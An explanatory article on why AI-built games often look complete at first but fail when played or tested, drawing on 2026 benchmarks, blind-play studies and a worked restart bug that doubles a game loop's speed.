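# Why AI-generated software often looks finished on a first pass but fails under playtesting and QA

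## What is a first pass, and what do playtesting and QA check?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind Claude and ChatGPT, can write a computer program from a description in ordinary English. By late 2026 that program can be a whole game, with music and scoring, and the person who asked for it may never see the code. Such games often look finished when they first open. People who keep playing them or test them methodically find rules that do nothing, or an ending with no way back to the start. Ordinary applications have the same problem, but it is clearest in games because even a small game has many interacting rules.

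In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking Claude on a whim for a game in which the player appreciates the differences between two computer-generated trees. Claude returned a spot-the-difference game that works on a phone and keeps a "herbarium" of the trees a player has completed, and Willison asked for no changes.

Many other people are doing this. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* describes players posting videos of playable AI-built demos on X, many of them close to well-known shooters, though anything original-looking still takes many turns of prompting, according to the article. Parker's *AI Vibe-Coding Just Hit The Video Game Industry Like An Avalanche* (2026) ties a surge of unofficial browser versions of commercial games to the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. At the end of October,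 itch.io, a site where small developers publish games, announced that the number of new game pages per day had doubled. Asked why, the site replied "take a guess", according to Slashdot's *Itch Is Being Flooded By AI-Generated Garbage* (2026). Walker's *2026 Has Already Seen More Games Added To Steam* (2026) reports that Steam, the largest PC games shop, had added more games by mid-October than in all of 2025. That count includes games made without AI, so it's weaker evidence about AI use.

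In *Приключения Лазейки*, an article for the Russian site Lifehacker, Козориз describes making a game with AI without any coding experience. Козориз first asked for a basic brick-breaking game with blocks, a bouncing ball, points, and the site's mascot in place of the paddle. The AI produced it almost at once, and it worked the first time, which delighted the author. Козориз then planned animated scenery and boss fights. The early bosses were placeholders that stood still, and the author soon concluded that the plans had to be scaled back.

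### Who has tested what

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for this way of working in February 2025, and people now use it loosely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources and settles on two definitions. In the minimum version, a developer states what they want mainly in natural language, and a model writes and revises the code. The strict version, Karpathy's original, adds that the developer reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects it mainly on how it behaves. *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) argues for keeping the strict sense. That sense is the useful one for thinking about testing, because someone who hasn't read the code can judge it only by the behaviour they happened to trigger.

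How much the model has checked its own work depends on the setup. In single-pass generation, the model writes the whole program without running it. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and react to the results over many steps. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* treats running code as the defining ability, since it lets the model move towards software that demonstrably works. He reserves "agentic engineering" for using such agents with proper review. But in May, Willison (2026) admitted that this and vibe coding had started to converge in his own work, so the same person may be careful at some times and careless at others.

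A first pass is the program that comes back from one prompt, before anyone outside the generating system has tested it. The program still counts as a first pass if an agent took many responses to write it and ran it along the way. *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents one attempt each at 111 browser games, and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about 20 responses per game before it delivered.

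### A small platform game

Suppose someone asks a model for a small platform game, where a character runs and jumps between ledges. It should have three coins worth 10 points each, spikes that take away one of the player's three lives, a door that opens at 30 points, and a restart button.

The state of this game is everything the program currently stores: the character's position and speed, the score, the lives left, which coins are gone, and whether the door is open. Its core loop is the cycle a player repeats. The player starts the game, jumps and collects coins until they win or lose, and then presses the restart button.

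The prompt is explicit about the number and value of the coins, the cost of the spikes, the three lives, the score that opens the door and the existence of the button. Almost anyone who typed it would also expect the following:

- A coin disappears when the character takes it, and pays once.
- One touch of the spikes costs one life. Games commonly check for contact sixty times a second, and a game that took a life at every check would use up all three in a twentieth of a second.
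- After a hit, the character reappears somewhere safe.
- Losing the last life ends the game, and going through the open door wins it.
- The character can reach every coin and the door, and can't fall out of the level for good.
- The screen shows the correct score and lives.
- Restart resets everything: score, lives, coins, door and position. It works in the middle of a jump, after a win, after a loss, and twice in a row.

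Willison's 2025 post describes professional developers as balancing requirements "both explicit and implied". Here the implied requirements outnumber the explicit ones and matter more than they seem to. Three coins at 10 points each make exactly the 30 points needed to win, so the game is unwinnable if even one coin is out of reach.

A defect is behaviour that departs from what someone asked for or could reasonably expect, so a failure on any item in that list is a defect, even though the prompt mentions none of them. To recognise a defect, a tester needs a test oracle, which is whatever the tester uses to decide whether a behaviour is right. The prompt is the oracle for the value of a coin, but other questions have no oracle, such as whether collected coins come back when the character dies.

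Either answer is defensible, but suppose the coins return and the score stays. A player can take the nearest coin, die on the spikes, take it again, die again, take it a third time, and walk through the door with one life left and two coins untouched. That is an exploit, a way to get a result without the effort the author intended. The author would probably never see it, because authors tend to follow the happy path, the sequence of actions they had in mind, with no mistakes, repetition or odd timing. In this game, that means collecting the three coins and going through the door without touching the spikes or using the restart button.

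You et al. wrote down unstated requirements beforehand. A model expanded each short game idea into a specification with a fixed template, which included feedback for invalid input, a failure state and a restart. They then broke each specification into separately observable behaviours, such as "Pressing the left arrow moves the player left". Each game had between 19 and 80 of these, with an average of 36. Such a list is called a rubric when testers use it to score a build (one runnable version of a program). When most people prompt a model to make a game, neither they nor the model has a rubric.

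### From building to being worth playing

A program can work up to a certain level and fail above it. A project may install, build and show a page while still breaking its own rules, as You and colleagues put it. These levels are roughly ordered, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Level | Evidence it needs | In the platform game |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | The tools that turn source code into a runnable program finish without an error | There is a page to open |
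| It loads | The opening screen appears | The character, coins, spikes and door are visible |
| It responds | An input, followed by the right change | The arrow keys move the character |
| Its core loop completes | Play from start to ending and into a new game | One win and one loss, each followed by a restart |
| It meets every requirement | A separate check of each item, with the state before and after | The door stays shut at 20 points and opens at 30 |
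| It survives unusual use | Repeated, mistimed and invalid actions, and long sessions | Restart in mid-jump; a coin and the spikes touched together |
| People want to play it | Players other than the author, who keep going by choice | Someone starts a second game unprompted |

A screenshot can show that a program built and loaded, but not that it responds to input, because seeing a response requires comparing two moments. A video can show responses, and even a complete game, but only along the route the person recording it chose. In one *WebGameBench* case, the model Kimi K2.5 produced a version of Breakout, the classic brick-breaking game, that loaded normally, but an error in the physics code broke the controls when play started. Build logs and screenshots can miss failures like this (You et al.).

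Their own procedure gives a fair idea of what the middle of the ladder involves. A model judge, meaning an AI model that scores a build, opened each game in a real browser and first ran a short smoke test to check that the game loaded, a player could get in, and the main screen worked. It then went through the specification, recording the state before each action, the action, and the visible result, and marked each item passed, failed or unverified. It could read the source code to explain a failure, but the rules did not let it treat code as proof that a behaviour worked. The game's response also had to be correct. If a player clicks one square of a board and a piece lands on the next, the check fails even though the game responded.

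The human reviewers in the same study used a simpler standard, close to the core-loop level. They counted a game as usable if a player could start it, use the main controls, see the rules take effect and the score or state change, and reach an ending. Mid-game deadlocks or wrong win conditions made it unusable. The full specification is a separate and much harder standard, and far fewer builds meet it.

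Quality assurance (QA) is systematic testing of whether a program does what it should, including under unusual use. Playtesting means having people or agents play a build to learn whether it works and what it's like to play. The two overlap a good deal, but a QA tester will check that the door stays shut at 20 points and opens at 30, while a playtester may report that nobody noticed the door open because it was off screen.

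Only playtesting checks the top level, and until recently AI-built games rarely reached it. Willison wrote in October that models had long been able to make something that looked like a game, but that making it fun was the hard part. He didn't expect them to manage it. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a game "a LOT more fun", and it did. He has since enjoyed four games that he built without looking at the code. This is one person's verdict on games he commissioned, though he had also met several people with similar experiences. A player can also enjoy a game whose restart button doesn't reset the score, so enjoyment is poor evidence that a game passes the lower levels.

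### Programs and products before AI

The gap between a program that runs and one that strangers can rely on is much older than AI. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks (1975) drew on his years managing IBM's Operating System/360. He asked why pairs of programmers working in garages hadn't replaced large teams, given newspaper stories of such pairs outdoing them. His answer was that the pair produces a program, which is complete in itself and ready for its author to run on the machine where it was written. A programming product is one that anybody can run, test, repair and extend. It needs documentation and many test cases that check the boundaries of the input, and Brooks estimated that it costs at least three times as much as the program. Fitting a program into a larger system of interacting programs also multiplies the cost by at least three, partly because testers must try the components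 in combination. Doing both costs nine times as much.

Brooks offered the threefold figure for a product as a rule of thumb. He was comparing the product with a debugged program, and a first pass has not yet been debugged. If a model cuts the writing to minutes while the checking takes as long as before, the multiple goes up.

Atari let any developer make games for its machines, and according to the textbook *Software Project Management*, the error-filled games that resulted helped cause the video game crash of 1983. Nintendo then required every game to pass QA. If a game failed, its developer had to fix it and resubmit it, and Nintendo paid only for the first attempt.

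In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the standard argument against relying on testing to find every bug. Testing can be used to show that bugs are present, he wrote, "but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. *Structured programming*, his shorter paper from 1969, concludes that sampling can't establish correctness.

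The remark has an exception. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if the set of inputs is finite. This is only practical if the set is also small, and Dijkstra's multiplier shows how quickly a finite set can become too large to test. One person could test the platform game's 32 combinations of coins taken and lives left in an afternoon. But the game also checks three keys sixty times a second, and each key can be up or down, so the timing of key presses allows 2^180 different inputs in one second of play.

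Dijkstra's second argument was about size. If each of *N* parts is correct with probability *p*, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly *p*^*N*. The average *WebGameBench* game has 36 checkable behaviours. If a model gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that all 36 are right is about 16%. At 99%, it is about 70%. Real behaviours aren't independent, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they make it less surprising that a game can do nearly everything correctly and still contain a defect.

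His remedy was to reason from the program's text instead of treating the program as a black box. Someone who is vibe coding in the strict sense chooses to treat the program as a black box, so they have to find the defects by playing.

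## How much of what AI builds from one prompt works when played?

In *WebGameBench*, a May 2026 test by You and colleagues using 111 browser games, the best of 12 coding agents delivered a playable game about three times in four and a game that met all its main requirements about one time in five. Other studies from 2026 report scores between about 40 and 70 out of 100, but those scores measure different things, and some of the spread comes from the choice of games and the scoring rules.

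### Browser games

The games ranged from puzzles and card games to racing and shooting, and each had to run without accounts or outside services. The model judge was an agent built on GPT-5.4, and it had up to two hours per game. Some states take a long time to reach by playing, so the judge could alter the program's state to set up, say, a score just below the target. It then had to make the last move as a player would. At the end it gave the game one of three labels:

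- **Excellent**: the game meets its main requirements completely and reliably.
- **Usable**: a player can get through the main path of the game, but something outside the core is wrong.
- **Unusable**: a player can't open the game or can't complete its core loop.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results. The judge gave valid labels to 104 of its games, rating 21 excellent, 59 usable and 24 unusable. The "usable rate" that You and colleagues report includes both excellent and usable games, so it was 76.9%, while the excellent rate was 20.2%. More than half of the games were usable but not excellent, meaning someone could play them through, but they didn't fully match the specification. In one farming game, for example, the main loop worked but the page never showed the crops growing.

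The weakest model, Kimi K2.5, had a usable rate of 38.3%. Excellent rates were low for every model, from 6.6% to Opus 4.7's 20.2%, and didn't always rise with the usable rate. You et al. ran DeepSeek-V4 Pro with and without step-by-step reasoning before it answered. Reasoning raised its usable rate from 44.1% to 62.2%, but the number of excellent games fell from 18 to 14, a difference that could easily be chance. Reasoning seems to have turned broken games into playable ones without increasing the number of excellent ones.

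If 20.2% of games are labelled "excellent" and games have an average of 36 checkable behaviours, Dijkstra's arithmetic would imply that a model got each behaviour right about 95.7% of the time. This is a rough estimate, partly because the label depends on the main requirements rather than all 36 behaviours. At that rate, about one behaviour in 23 is wrong, so a person who tries ten has a good chance of finding no faults.

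Before any agent started work, You and colleagues also sorted the specifications into four levels of expected difficulty, based on the number of pages and, more heavily, the depth of the rules. A game that fits on one page but has many interacting conditions is already at level 3. The rates below pool all the models' results.

| Difficulty level | Specifications | Usable or excellent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
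| 1 | 12 | 123 of 167 builds | 73.7% |
| 2 | 21 | 220 of 289 builds | 76.1% |
| 3 | 71 | 494 of 948 builds | 52.1% |
| 4 | 7 | 12 of 95 builds | 12.6% |

The fall at level 3 is well supported because it is based on 71 different games. The 12.6% at level 4 is much less reliable. It is based on 95 builds, but these are repeated builds of the same seven games by different models, so one or two unusual specifications could change the rate a lot.

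These rates could be too high or too low as a guide to ordinary use. They may be too high because the agents could use tools and had a detailed specification, whereas someone who types a single line leaves the model to guess most of the rules. But the judge was strict about its top label, marking 12 games as merely usable that human reviewers had called excellent, so the one-in-five figure is probably low by a normal player's standards. The 76.9% figure is more reliable because the judge and the reviewers agreed much more often about whether a game was playable at all.

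### Complete games in Godot

*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) sets a higher bar than a browser game, which can be very small. Its 140 tasks use Godot, a free game engine used by professionals and amateurs, and cover 15 genres, including platformers, strategy games and visual novels. Each brief describes the experience a player should have and requires a finished small game, not a prototype. One describes a dark-fantasy battle game with several maps, different kinds of soldier, and title, briefing and results screens.

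The agent had two hours, a library of free artwork and a tool for taking screenshots of its own game. It never saw the rubric of up to 24 items that a human annotator had written alongside the brief. The annotator also built a minimal version of the game to check that the task was possible.

Luo and colleagues required each agent to submit its game with one to ten recordings of keyboard and mouse input. For each recording, the test program started a fresh copy of the game, replayed the input and filmed the screen. A second model, GPT-5.5, judged the game from this film instead of playing it. It viewed two frames per second from up to 20 seconds of film and scored each rubric item from 0 to 1. If seeing a feature once was enough to prove it existed, the best recording set the score. For qualities that should hold throughout, such as readable text, the score was an average over the recordings.

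This makes the test repeatable, since nobody has to work out how to play 140 unfamiliar games. It also means the agent chose what the judge saw. A recording could begin from a prepared state, such as the middle of a battle or the victory screen. The judge couldn't detect a broken restart button unless a recording showed it being pressed. The scores therefore describe roughly how the games work when played as the agent expected.

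The final score for a game, which the paper reports as a percentage, is:

Score = BUILD × (0.15 *M* + 0.35 *D* + 0.15 *V* + 0.35 *A*)

BUILD is 1 if the game launches and the test program can read at least one recording, and 0 otherwise. *M* is core mechanics, meaning the rules and how the game changes when the player acts. *D* is depth of content, *V* is whether a player can see what is going on, and *A* is art and presentation.

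Opus 4.7 again did best, with 41.46%. It scored 55.34 for mechanics, 39.48 for depth, 42.78 for functional visuals and 36.86 for art. GPT-5.5 was close behind at 39.49%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 2.15%, largely because it often failed to submit valid recordings, so its score reflects a failure to follow instructions more than bad games.

The 41.46% score is an average of partial marks, with 70% of the weight on content and art, so it isn't the share of games that worked. The weights matter little, since a plain average of the four categories gives Opus 4.7 about 43.6. The wording of the rubric matters more. In the battle game, the first item under mechanics covers selecting a soldier and moving it to a legal square. Even if that works perfectly, the item earns at most half marks if the soldiers are plain coloured shapes. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could make something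 fit to publish, and the agents mostly couldn't. The total doesn't show how many of the games had broken rules.

The link between a game's looks and its other qualities varied by model. In the games MiMo-V2.5-Pro built, the art score rose moderately with the mechanics score, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In Kimi K2.6's games, art was only loosely related to the other categories. Its correlation with functional visuals, the other category a player judges by eye, was just 0.11, so a good-looking Kimi game could easily be one in which the player can't tell what is happening.

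### Newer models

Both benchmarks tested models available by the middle of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. In October, *Recursive Game Creator* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 71.26 for GPT-6 Astra on tasks from *GameCraft-Bench*. The paper is about a system that revises games over several rounds, but this score is the baseline before any revision.

The scores of 41.46 and 71.26 aren't directly comparable, because the older one covers all 140 tasks and the newer one covers only 45 selected tasks. GPT-5.5, which appears in both papers, scored 39.49 on the full set and 49.58 in the table with GPT-6 Astra. Its name and effort setting were the same in both, so the gap of about ten points must come from the selection of tasks or from some other difference in how the researchers ran it. The set-up can matter even more, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 2.15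 in the first paper and 26.90 in the second, where it ran inside a different agent program.

A comparison within the newer table is fairer. GPT-6 Astra scores 21.7 points higher there than GPT-5.5, apparently on the same 45 tasks. The two models ran in different set-ups, which may explain some of the difference, but it's still a big improvement between two models from the same year.

Chen, Wu and colleagues also reproduce results from GameASG-Bench, a benchmark with a much harsher scoring rule. Each of its 47 browser games counts as a success only if it passes every check of its source code, startup and required gameplay.

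| Model and effort setting | Start-up checks passed | Required gameplay checks passed | Games that passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 97.1% | 84.1% | 9 of 47 (19.1%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.2% | 89.9% | 24 of 47 (51.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, ultra | 99.0% | 92.7% | 26 of 47 (55.3%) |

At its high setting, GPT-6 Astra scores 71.26 on one benchmark and 19.1% on the other. These results are compatible because a game can earn partial credit on the first benchmark, but a single failure disqualifies it on the second. With the ultra setting, the share of gameplay checks that pass rises by less than nine points, yet the number of complete games almost triples, as expected from Dijkstra's arithmetic when each game has many checks. Some of the failures are in source-code checks and might never be noticed by a player, so the share of games that play correctly could be higher than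 the figures in the last column.

Even so, only the start-up column matches a first impression. Almost all the games GPT-6 Astra built at the high setting opened correctly, but about four in five failed at least one later check.

### Rebuilding a known game

When an agent invents a game from a brief, it can be hard to say what the correct behaviour is. In *SWE-Game* (September 2026), Chen, Wei and colleagues addressed this by building the correct versions first. They made 41 Godot games, 24 in 2D and 17 in 3D, and derived 247 tasks from them. In some tasks, the agent repairs a game or moves it to another engine. In the other three types, it builds a game from a short brief, a full design document or an unfinished skeleton of the program.

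The short brief is the closest of these to an ordinary prompt. The one for a game called Beacon Relay describes a compact 3D obstacle course in which the player reaches a series of beacons, can recover from falls and eventually finishes. The agent decides the layout, how the movement feels and the rule for the beacons. But it also receives the artwork and a video of the original game, which is a lot more help than most people give a model. It can also take many steps to build the game. Claude Opus 5 used about 111 tool calls per game.

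Opus 5 had the best score of the six models on all three construction tasks. It got 50.38 out of 100 from the short brief, 59.68 from the design document and 54.06 from the skeleton. On the short brief, the other five models scored between 27.00 and 39.01. The total is a weighted sum of five parts, which for Opus 5 look like this:

| Part | Weight | Opus 5, short brief | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|---|
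| Content | 42.50% | 48.26 | Looked for the required content and the supplied artwork |
| Mechanics | 26.71% | 27.55 | Performed their own actions and read the resulting state from the engine |
| Appearance | 15.00% | 69.23 | Had a vision model score frames from the game |
| Playability | 13.36% | 80.99 | Replayed demonstrations that the agent had recorded |
| Design document | 2.43% | 53.85 | Assessed the agent's own plan and whether the game matched it |

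The games did well on playability, where the agent picked the actions, but badly on mechanics, where the testers picked them. The appearance score is also far above the one for mechanics. The testers ran each game a second time without pressing any keys and gave no credit for a result that happened anyway. The features in the demonstrations therefore did respond to the player, but they didn't represent the rest of the game very well.

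Some of the 72 points missing from the mechanics score, though, must reflect differences from the original game that no player would call defects, because part of the score comes from replaying input that testers recorded on the original, with the original timing. Suppose a jump in the original takes half a second to clear a gap, and the agent has built a wider gap with a stronger jump to match. The new game may work well, but the old input could land the character in the gap.

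This is unlikely to explain all the failures. To validate their tests, Chen, Wei and colleagues had people examine 1,200 behaviours, mostly mechanics with some content, in 100 games that agents had built. The reviewers found 748 to be defective. The researchers didn't choose the behaviours purely at random, so this isn't an estimate of the failure rate, but it does confirm that a great many of the failures were real. In Opus 5's games, the most common problem was a missing requirement.

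Giving Opus 5 a full design document raised its content score by about 13 points and its playability score by 11, but its mechanics score only rose from 27.55 to 32.96. The document for Beacon Relay specifies how many seconds the player has to carry each energy cell and how much time they regain by stomping on an enemy. Since the mechanics score stays this low even when the rules are written out, vague prompts can't be the whole reason for broken mechanics. The replayed timing makes it hard to be sure how much of the remaining gap is due to the model.

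### Blind play

Software did most of the playing in all the tests so far. For *Cheap Fun*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic of Turin, Riggio had 27 people play AI-made and human-made versions of the same games without telling them which was which. Most of the players worked in the games industry.

The originals, *Celeste Classic* and *Mind The Gap*, came from game jams, events where developers make a game in a few days. *Celeste Classic* is a platform game that depends on precise jumps, and in *Mind The Gap* the player lays out underground railway lines before the stations overflow. Riggio recreated both, along with a card game that the players didn't test, by prompting GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all 2025 models that are now well behind the best. The models wrote each program without running it. Riggio then ran it, described any problems in plain language and asked for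 a new version, up to 15 times.

The first response in each attempt therefore shows what the AI builds in a single pass. Only 57.8% of these programs were technically functional. None of the 126 first versions met Riggio's minimum standard, which required a game to have all its basic mechanics and let a player finish without getting stuck. By the fifth version, 18% of attempts had met it, and by the fifteenth, 96% had.

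The 27 players saw the improved versions, so their judgments apply to AI-built games after revision, not to a first pass. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the originals an average of 5.14 and the AI versions 3.93. The biggest difference was in looks, but that comparison isn't fair because Riggio had told the models to use simple placeholder graphics. Without looks, the gap shrinks from 1.2 points to about 0.9. For enjoyment alone, the originals averaged 5.07 and the AI versions 4.12. Five of the 27 players preferred the AI version of *Celeste Classic*, and four preferred the AI version of *Mind The Gap*.

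After each game, the players guessed whether a human or an AI had made it. Only 18.5% thought a human had made the AI version of *Celeste Classic*, compared with 40.7% for the AI version of *Mind The Gap*. Riggio attributes the difference to genre, arguing that a model can imitate a logic game more easily than one that depends on how a jump feels. The order of play may also explain it. Everyone played the original *Celeste Classic* before the AI version but played the AI version of *Mind The Gap* first, so they had an original to compare with only for *Celeste Classic*. All 27 people played in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effects of genre and order.

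The players also attributed 18.5% of the human-made games to AI, so some evidently found the originals rough as well. This matters when a benchmark compares a model's first attempt with perfection.

### Four games that one author enjoyed

The main evidence that benchmark scores understate what current models can do comes from people who use them. Willison argues that October 2026 was a turning point for games, as November 2025 was for coding agents. He thinks Claude Opus 5.5 has become much better at 3D modelling, music and game design, and that games that play well are now "shockingly easy" to build.

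His best example is the tree game that he accepted without changes. The prompt was two sentences long, and the second told Claude to think hard about making the game fun and beautiful. According to Willison's original note, Claude then worked for three hours and seven minutes before it returned anything, which is longer than the agents had in either *WebGameBench* or *GameCraft-Bench*. A recent model can do hours of work from a single prompt, and that may be part of why the result was so good.

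At least two of the other three games he enjoyed needed more than one prompt. The first version of Emberwick, a fantasy role-playing game, worked very well but had a completely flat landscape, so he asked for hills, tunnels and a troll's cave. Battle Drones, a strategy game, became fun in its fourth version.

Willison's judgement is worth taking seriously because he had been trying similar tests for months and had been less impressed. In August, he gave GPT-5.6 Sol a single prompt for a game about raccoons who rob a museum. He liked the result better than Claude Fable 5's attempt at the same game, but he also found an enormous black sphere floating over each raccoon's head, which the agent had missed in its own screenshots. He used similar methods two months later and reached a different verdict, so the models have probably changed. The jump in GPT-6 Astra's benchmark score is further evidence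 of this, although Willison thinks the model has a weaker sense of fun than Opus 5.5.

It is much harder to estimate an average rate from Willison's games. If only 20% of one-prompt games came out complete, as with Opus 4.7 in the spring, someone who tried four ideas would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one complete game, and someone who tried ten would have an 89% chance. Many people are trying this, and those who get a delightful result are the most likely to write about it, so stories like Willison's would exist even if nothing had improved.

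Four successes out of four would be only slightly stronger evidence. In a random sample of games, each tried once, a true success rate of 47% would still produce four successes in a row about one time in 20. Willison's games weren't a random sample, because he chose the ideas and decided which games to write about, and he improved at least two of them along the way.

The size of the game also matters. A spot-the-difference game has few rules and would probably fall into one of the two easier levels of *WebGameBench*. Opus 4.7 delivered a playable build for 28 of the 33 games it was scored on at those levels, so small games normally worked on the first try months before October. The new part is that the spot-the-difference game was also a pleasure to play, which none of these benchmarks would have detected. Luo and colleagues state that theirs doesn't measure whether a game is fun.

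None of these benchmark papers tested Opus 5.5, the model behind Willison's claim. Its usable rate could well be above the 76.9% Opus 4.7 reached in May, but four games are too few to show by how much.

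## What breaks behind a convincing screen, and why does the model not notice?

Most of the problems that reviewers find in agent-built games are missing requirements or faulty rules, which may not show on the opening screen. Agents overlook these problems partly because the prompt omits requirements and partly because they test too little of what they build. Experiments support both causes. Training may also favour programs that look right, but that is still conjecture.

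### Six kinds of defect

*GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair broken games, divides bugs into 61 subcategories, from physics to the in-game economy. Players describe a defect by its effect, and six effects cover the cases here: unresponsive controls, wrong collisions, missing state changes, wins or losses that never trigger, failed restarts, and features that appear on screen but do nothing.

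A page can look complete even though its controls don't work, as in Kimi K2.5's Breakout for *WebGameBench*. The same model's Tetris also loaded, but its phone layout and touch-handling code interfered, and the judge never obtained reliable evidence that the game was playable. Claude Opus 4.6 built both games from the same specifications with a working score and controls, so the specifications weren't the obstacle. You et al. also describe an UNO-style card game in which a decorative layer covered and blocked the draw pile.

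A game registers a collision when its code calculates that two objects have touched, but that result can differ from what the screen shows. *From Code to Playable Systems* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trap that goes off on floor that looks safe.

Sometimes a game doesn't move on to its next state. A Tetris-like game in *WebGameBench* cleared lines and scored combinations correctly, but reaching the target score did not advance the level. The human reviewers had found level progression hard to check in a short game, but the judge exposed the bug by starting from a prepared score close to the target.

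Endings can fail in the same way. In a Gold Miner game, where the player lowers a hook to collect valuables before time runs out, a player who reached the target score still lost when the countdown ended. In the UNO-style game, a player who got rid of every card did not immediately win.

A developer's post called *Velocity Puck's Major Frame-Rate Performance Bug Fix (Animation Loop Issue)* describes a bug in a browser game, which players reported ran unusually fast after they restarted it. A few lines of code caused the bug, and the platform game could easily have the same one.

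The last kind of defect is a visible feature that isn't connected to anything. In *Mini-Loot*, Berube describes asking Gemini 3.1 Pro for a game with 24 rounds of combat. An upgrade screen appeared after every second battle, as requested, but none of the options did anything. The upgrade data didn't have the structure the rest of the code required, even though the program clearly defined that structure.

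Occasionally the screen is worse than the rules behind it. Kimi K2.5's tile-matching game for *WebGameBench* opened on a blank page, but the board, matching rules and score partly worked when the judge entered the game scene directly.

### Missing requirements and faulty rules

These cases don't show which defects are common. In *SWE-Game*, Chen and colleagues analysed reviewed games from three models and assigned each problem a main category from a set of seven.

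Missing requirements were the largest category of problems in the games made by GPT-5.6 Luna (56.4%) and Claude Opus 5 (36.9%). In GLM5.3 Flash's games, the largest category was errors in game logic (52.2%). Another 17.3% of the problems in GPT-5.6 Luna's games were engine integration errors, where scripts, scenes and other resources did not connect properly.

Each percentage is a share of one model's own problems, and a single game could contribute several. So the figures don't show that GPT-5.6 Luna left out more than Opus 5 did, or how likely a given game is to have a missing requirement.

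Chen and colleagues point out that missing requirements and faulty logic need different checks. A tester can find faulty logic by triggering a rule and looking at what changes, but a missing rule can't be triggered. If a model never writes the rule that spikes cost a life, the program runs without an error and the spikes look exactly as they should. To find the omission, someone has to compare the finished game with a list of what it should contain.

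### A restart that doubles the speed

Browser games usually run in a loop. MDN's *Anatomy of a video game* explains a simple form of it, in which a function does the work for one frame and then asks the browser to call it again for the next frame. Suppose a model writes the platform game like this, in JavaScript:

```
function update() {
  movePlayer();
  checkCoinsAndSpikes();
  drawEverything();
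  requestAnimationFrame(update);
}

function startGame() {
  score = 0;
  lives = 3;
  resetCoinsAndDoor();
  putPlayerAtStart();
  requestAnimationFrame(update);
}

startButton.onclick = startGame;
restartButton.onclick = startGame;
```

`requestAnimationFrame(update)` schedules `update` to run once, just before the browser next draws the screen. On an ordinary display, the browser draws the screen sixty times a second.

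When the player presses the start button, `startGame` sets the score and lives, puts everything in place and requests the first call to `update`. Each call requests the next one, so the game updates once per frame. At 60 frames per second, a character that moves 4 pixels per update travels 240 pixels per second.

Now the player presses restart in the middle of the game. `startGame` resets every value correctly and requests a call to `update`. But the old loop is still running and has requested a call too. The browser makes both calls in the next frame, and each requests another. From then on the game updates twice per frame, and the character runs at 480 pixels per second. Another restart adds a third loop.

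Gravity speeds up along with everything else, so a jump has the same height and length as before but takes half the time. The player can still reach every coin and the door. The game is much harder to control, but a test that only checks whether the level can be won would still pass.

A compiler can't catch this, because it checks whether code follows the rules of the language, and those rules allow calling a function twice. The line that starts the second loop is also the line the game needs to start.

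A screenshot can't reveal it either, because a single frame doesn't show speed. Even one taken straight after the restart looks right, with a score of 0, three lives, three coins and a shut door.

A first playthrough, from the start button to the open door, calls `startGame` once, so there is only one loop. Reloading the page also restarts the program, so an author who reloads after every change could play the game dozens of times without seeing the bug.

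Pressing the restart button doesn't always reveal the bug. Suppose the model wrote `update` to stop requesting new calls when the game ends. If the player restarts after a win or a loss, the old loop has already stopped, and the new game runs at the right speed. Only a restart during play leaves two loops running.

Velocity Puck had almost the same fault. It used a timer that called its update function sixty times a second, and every restart added another timer. *Delta time bug in firefox?*, a post on a forum for the Babylon.js graphics library, describes a game that ran at double speed when its developer returned to its address in Firefox. Reloading the page fixed it. The cause was code that started a loop while one was already running, though the developer first suspected the browser.

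A short fix is to start the loop once, when the page loads, and have `startGame` only reset the values. The bugs that *GameXpert-Bench* plants in its games are similarly small. Most change one or two lines, and their effects often appear only during play.

### What a successful compile predicts

Compiling is easy to check automatically, so it matters how well it predicts whether a game works. *Mage* (Liu and Tatar, 2026) tested four fairly small open models in 858 attempts to write 26 simple games for Unity, a widely used game engine. In some attempts the model received a plain-language description of the game, and in others a structured description that software had extracted from a working version.

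With ordinary descriptions, 168 of 312 programs compiled, and 135 of those, about four in five, also built their opening scene without crashing. Compiling is a useful minimum requirement because a program can't start without it.

Liu and Tatar also compared each program's code with the working version, looking for the same chain of events, conditions and effects that leads to a win. With ordinary descriptions, all four models scored about 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match.

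The score of 0.115 overstates how well the models did. Three of the 26 working versions have no recorded path to a win, and the scoring rule counts an empty path in the new program as a perfect match for an empty path in the original. Those three matches account for the whole score (3/26 = 0.115), so the models matched nothing in the other 23 games.

Those games were not necessarily broken. The comparison depends on the names of program parts and the exact wording of conditions, which an ordinary description doesn't give the model. A game that worked perfectly but used different names would also score zero. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly says that the score comes from reading the code and doesn't measure how often play succeeds. Liu and Tatar didn't test whether anyone could finish the games.

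The structured descriptions had the opposite effect. With the shorter version, the models' scores for matching the steps to a win rose to between 0.82 and 1.00, while the share of programs that started fell from 43% to 14%. Liu and Tatar conclude that, in this setting, compile rates fall as functional correctness rises.

That conclusion goes further than the data. The structured descriptions contained the full code of the original rules, so a close match is unsurprising. The comparison is also between two kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show that, among programs written from the same prompt, the ones that compile are worse. But a model can raise its compile rate by attempting less, because a short program with few rules has fewer places for an error.

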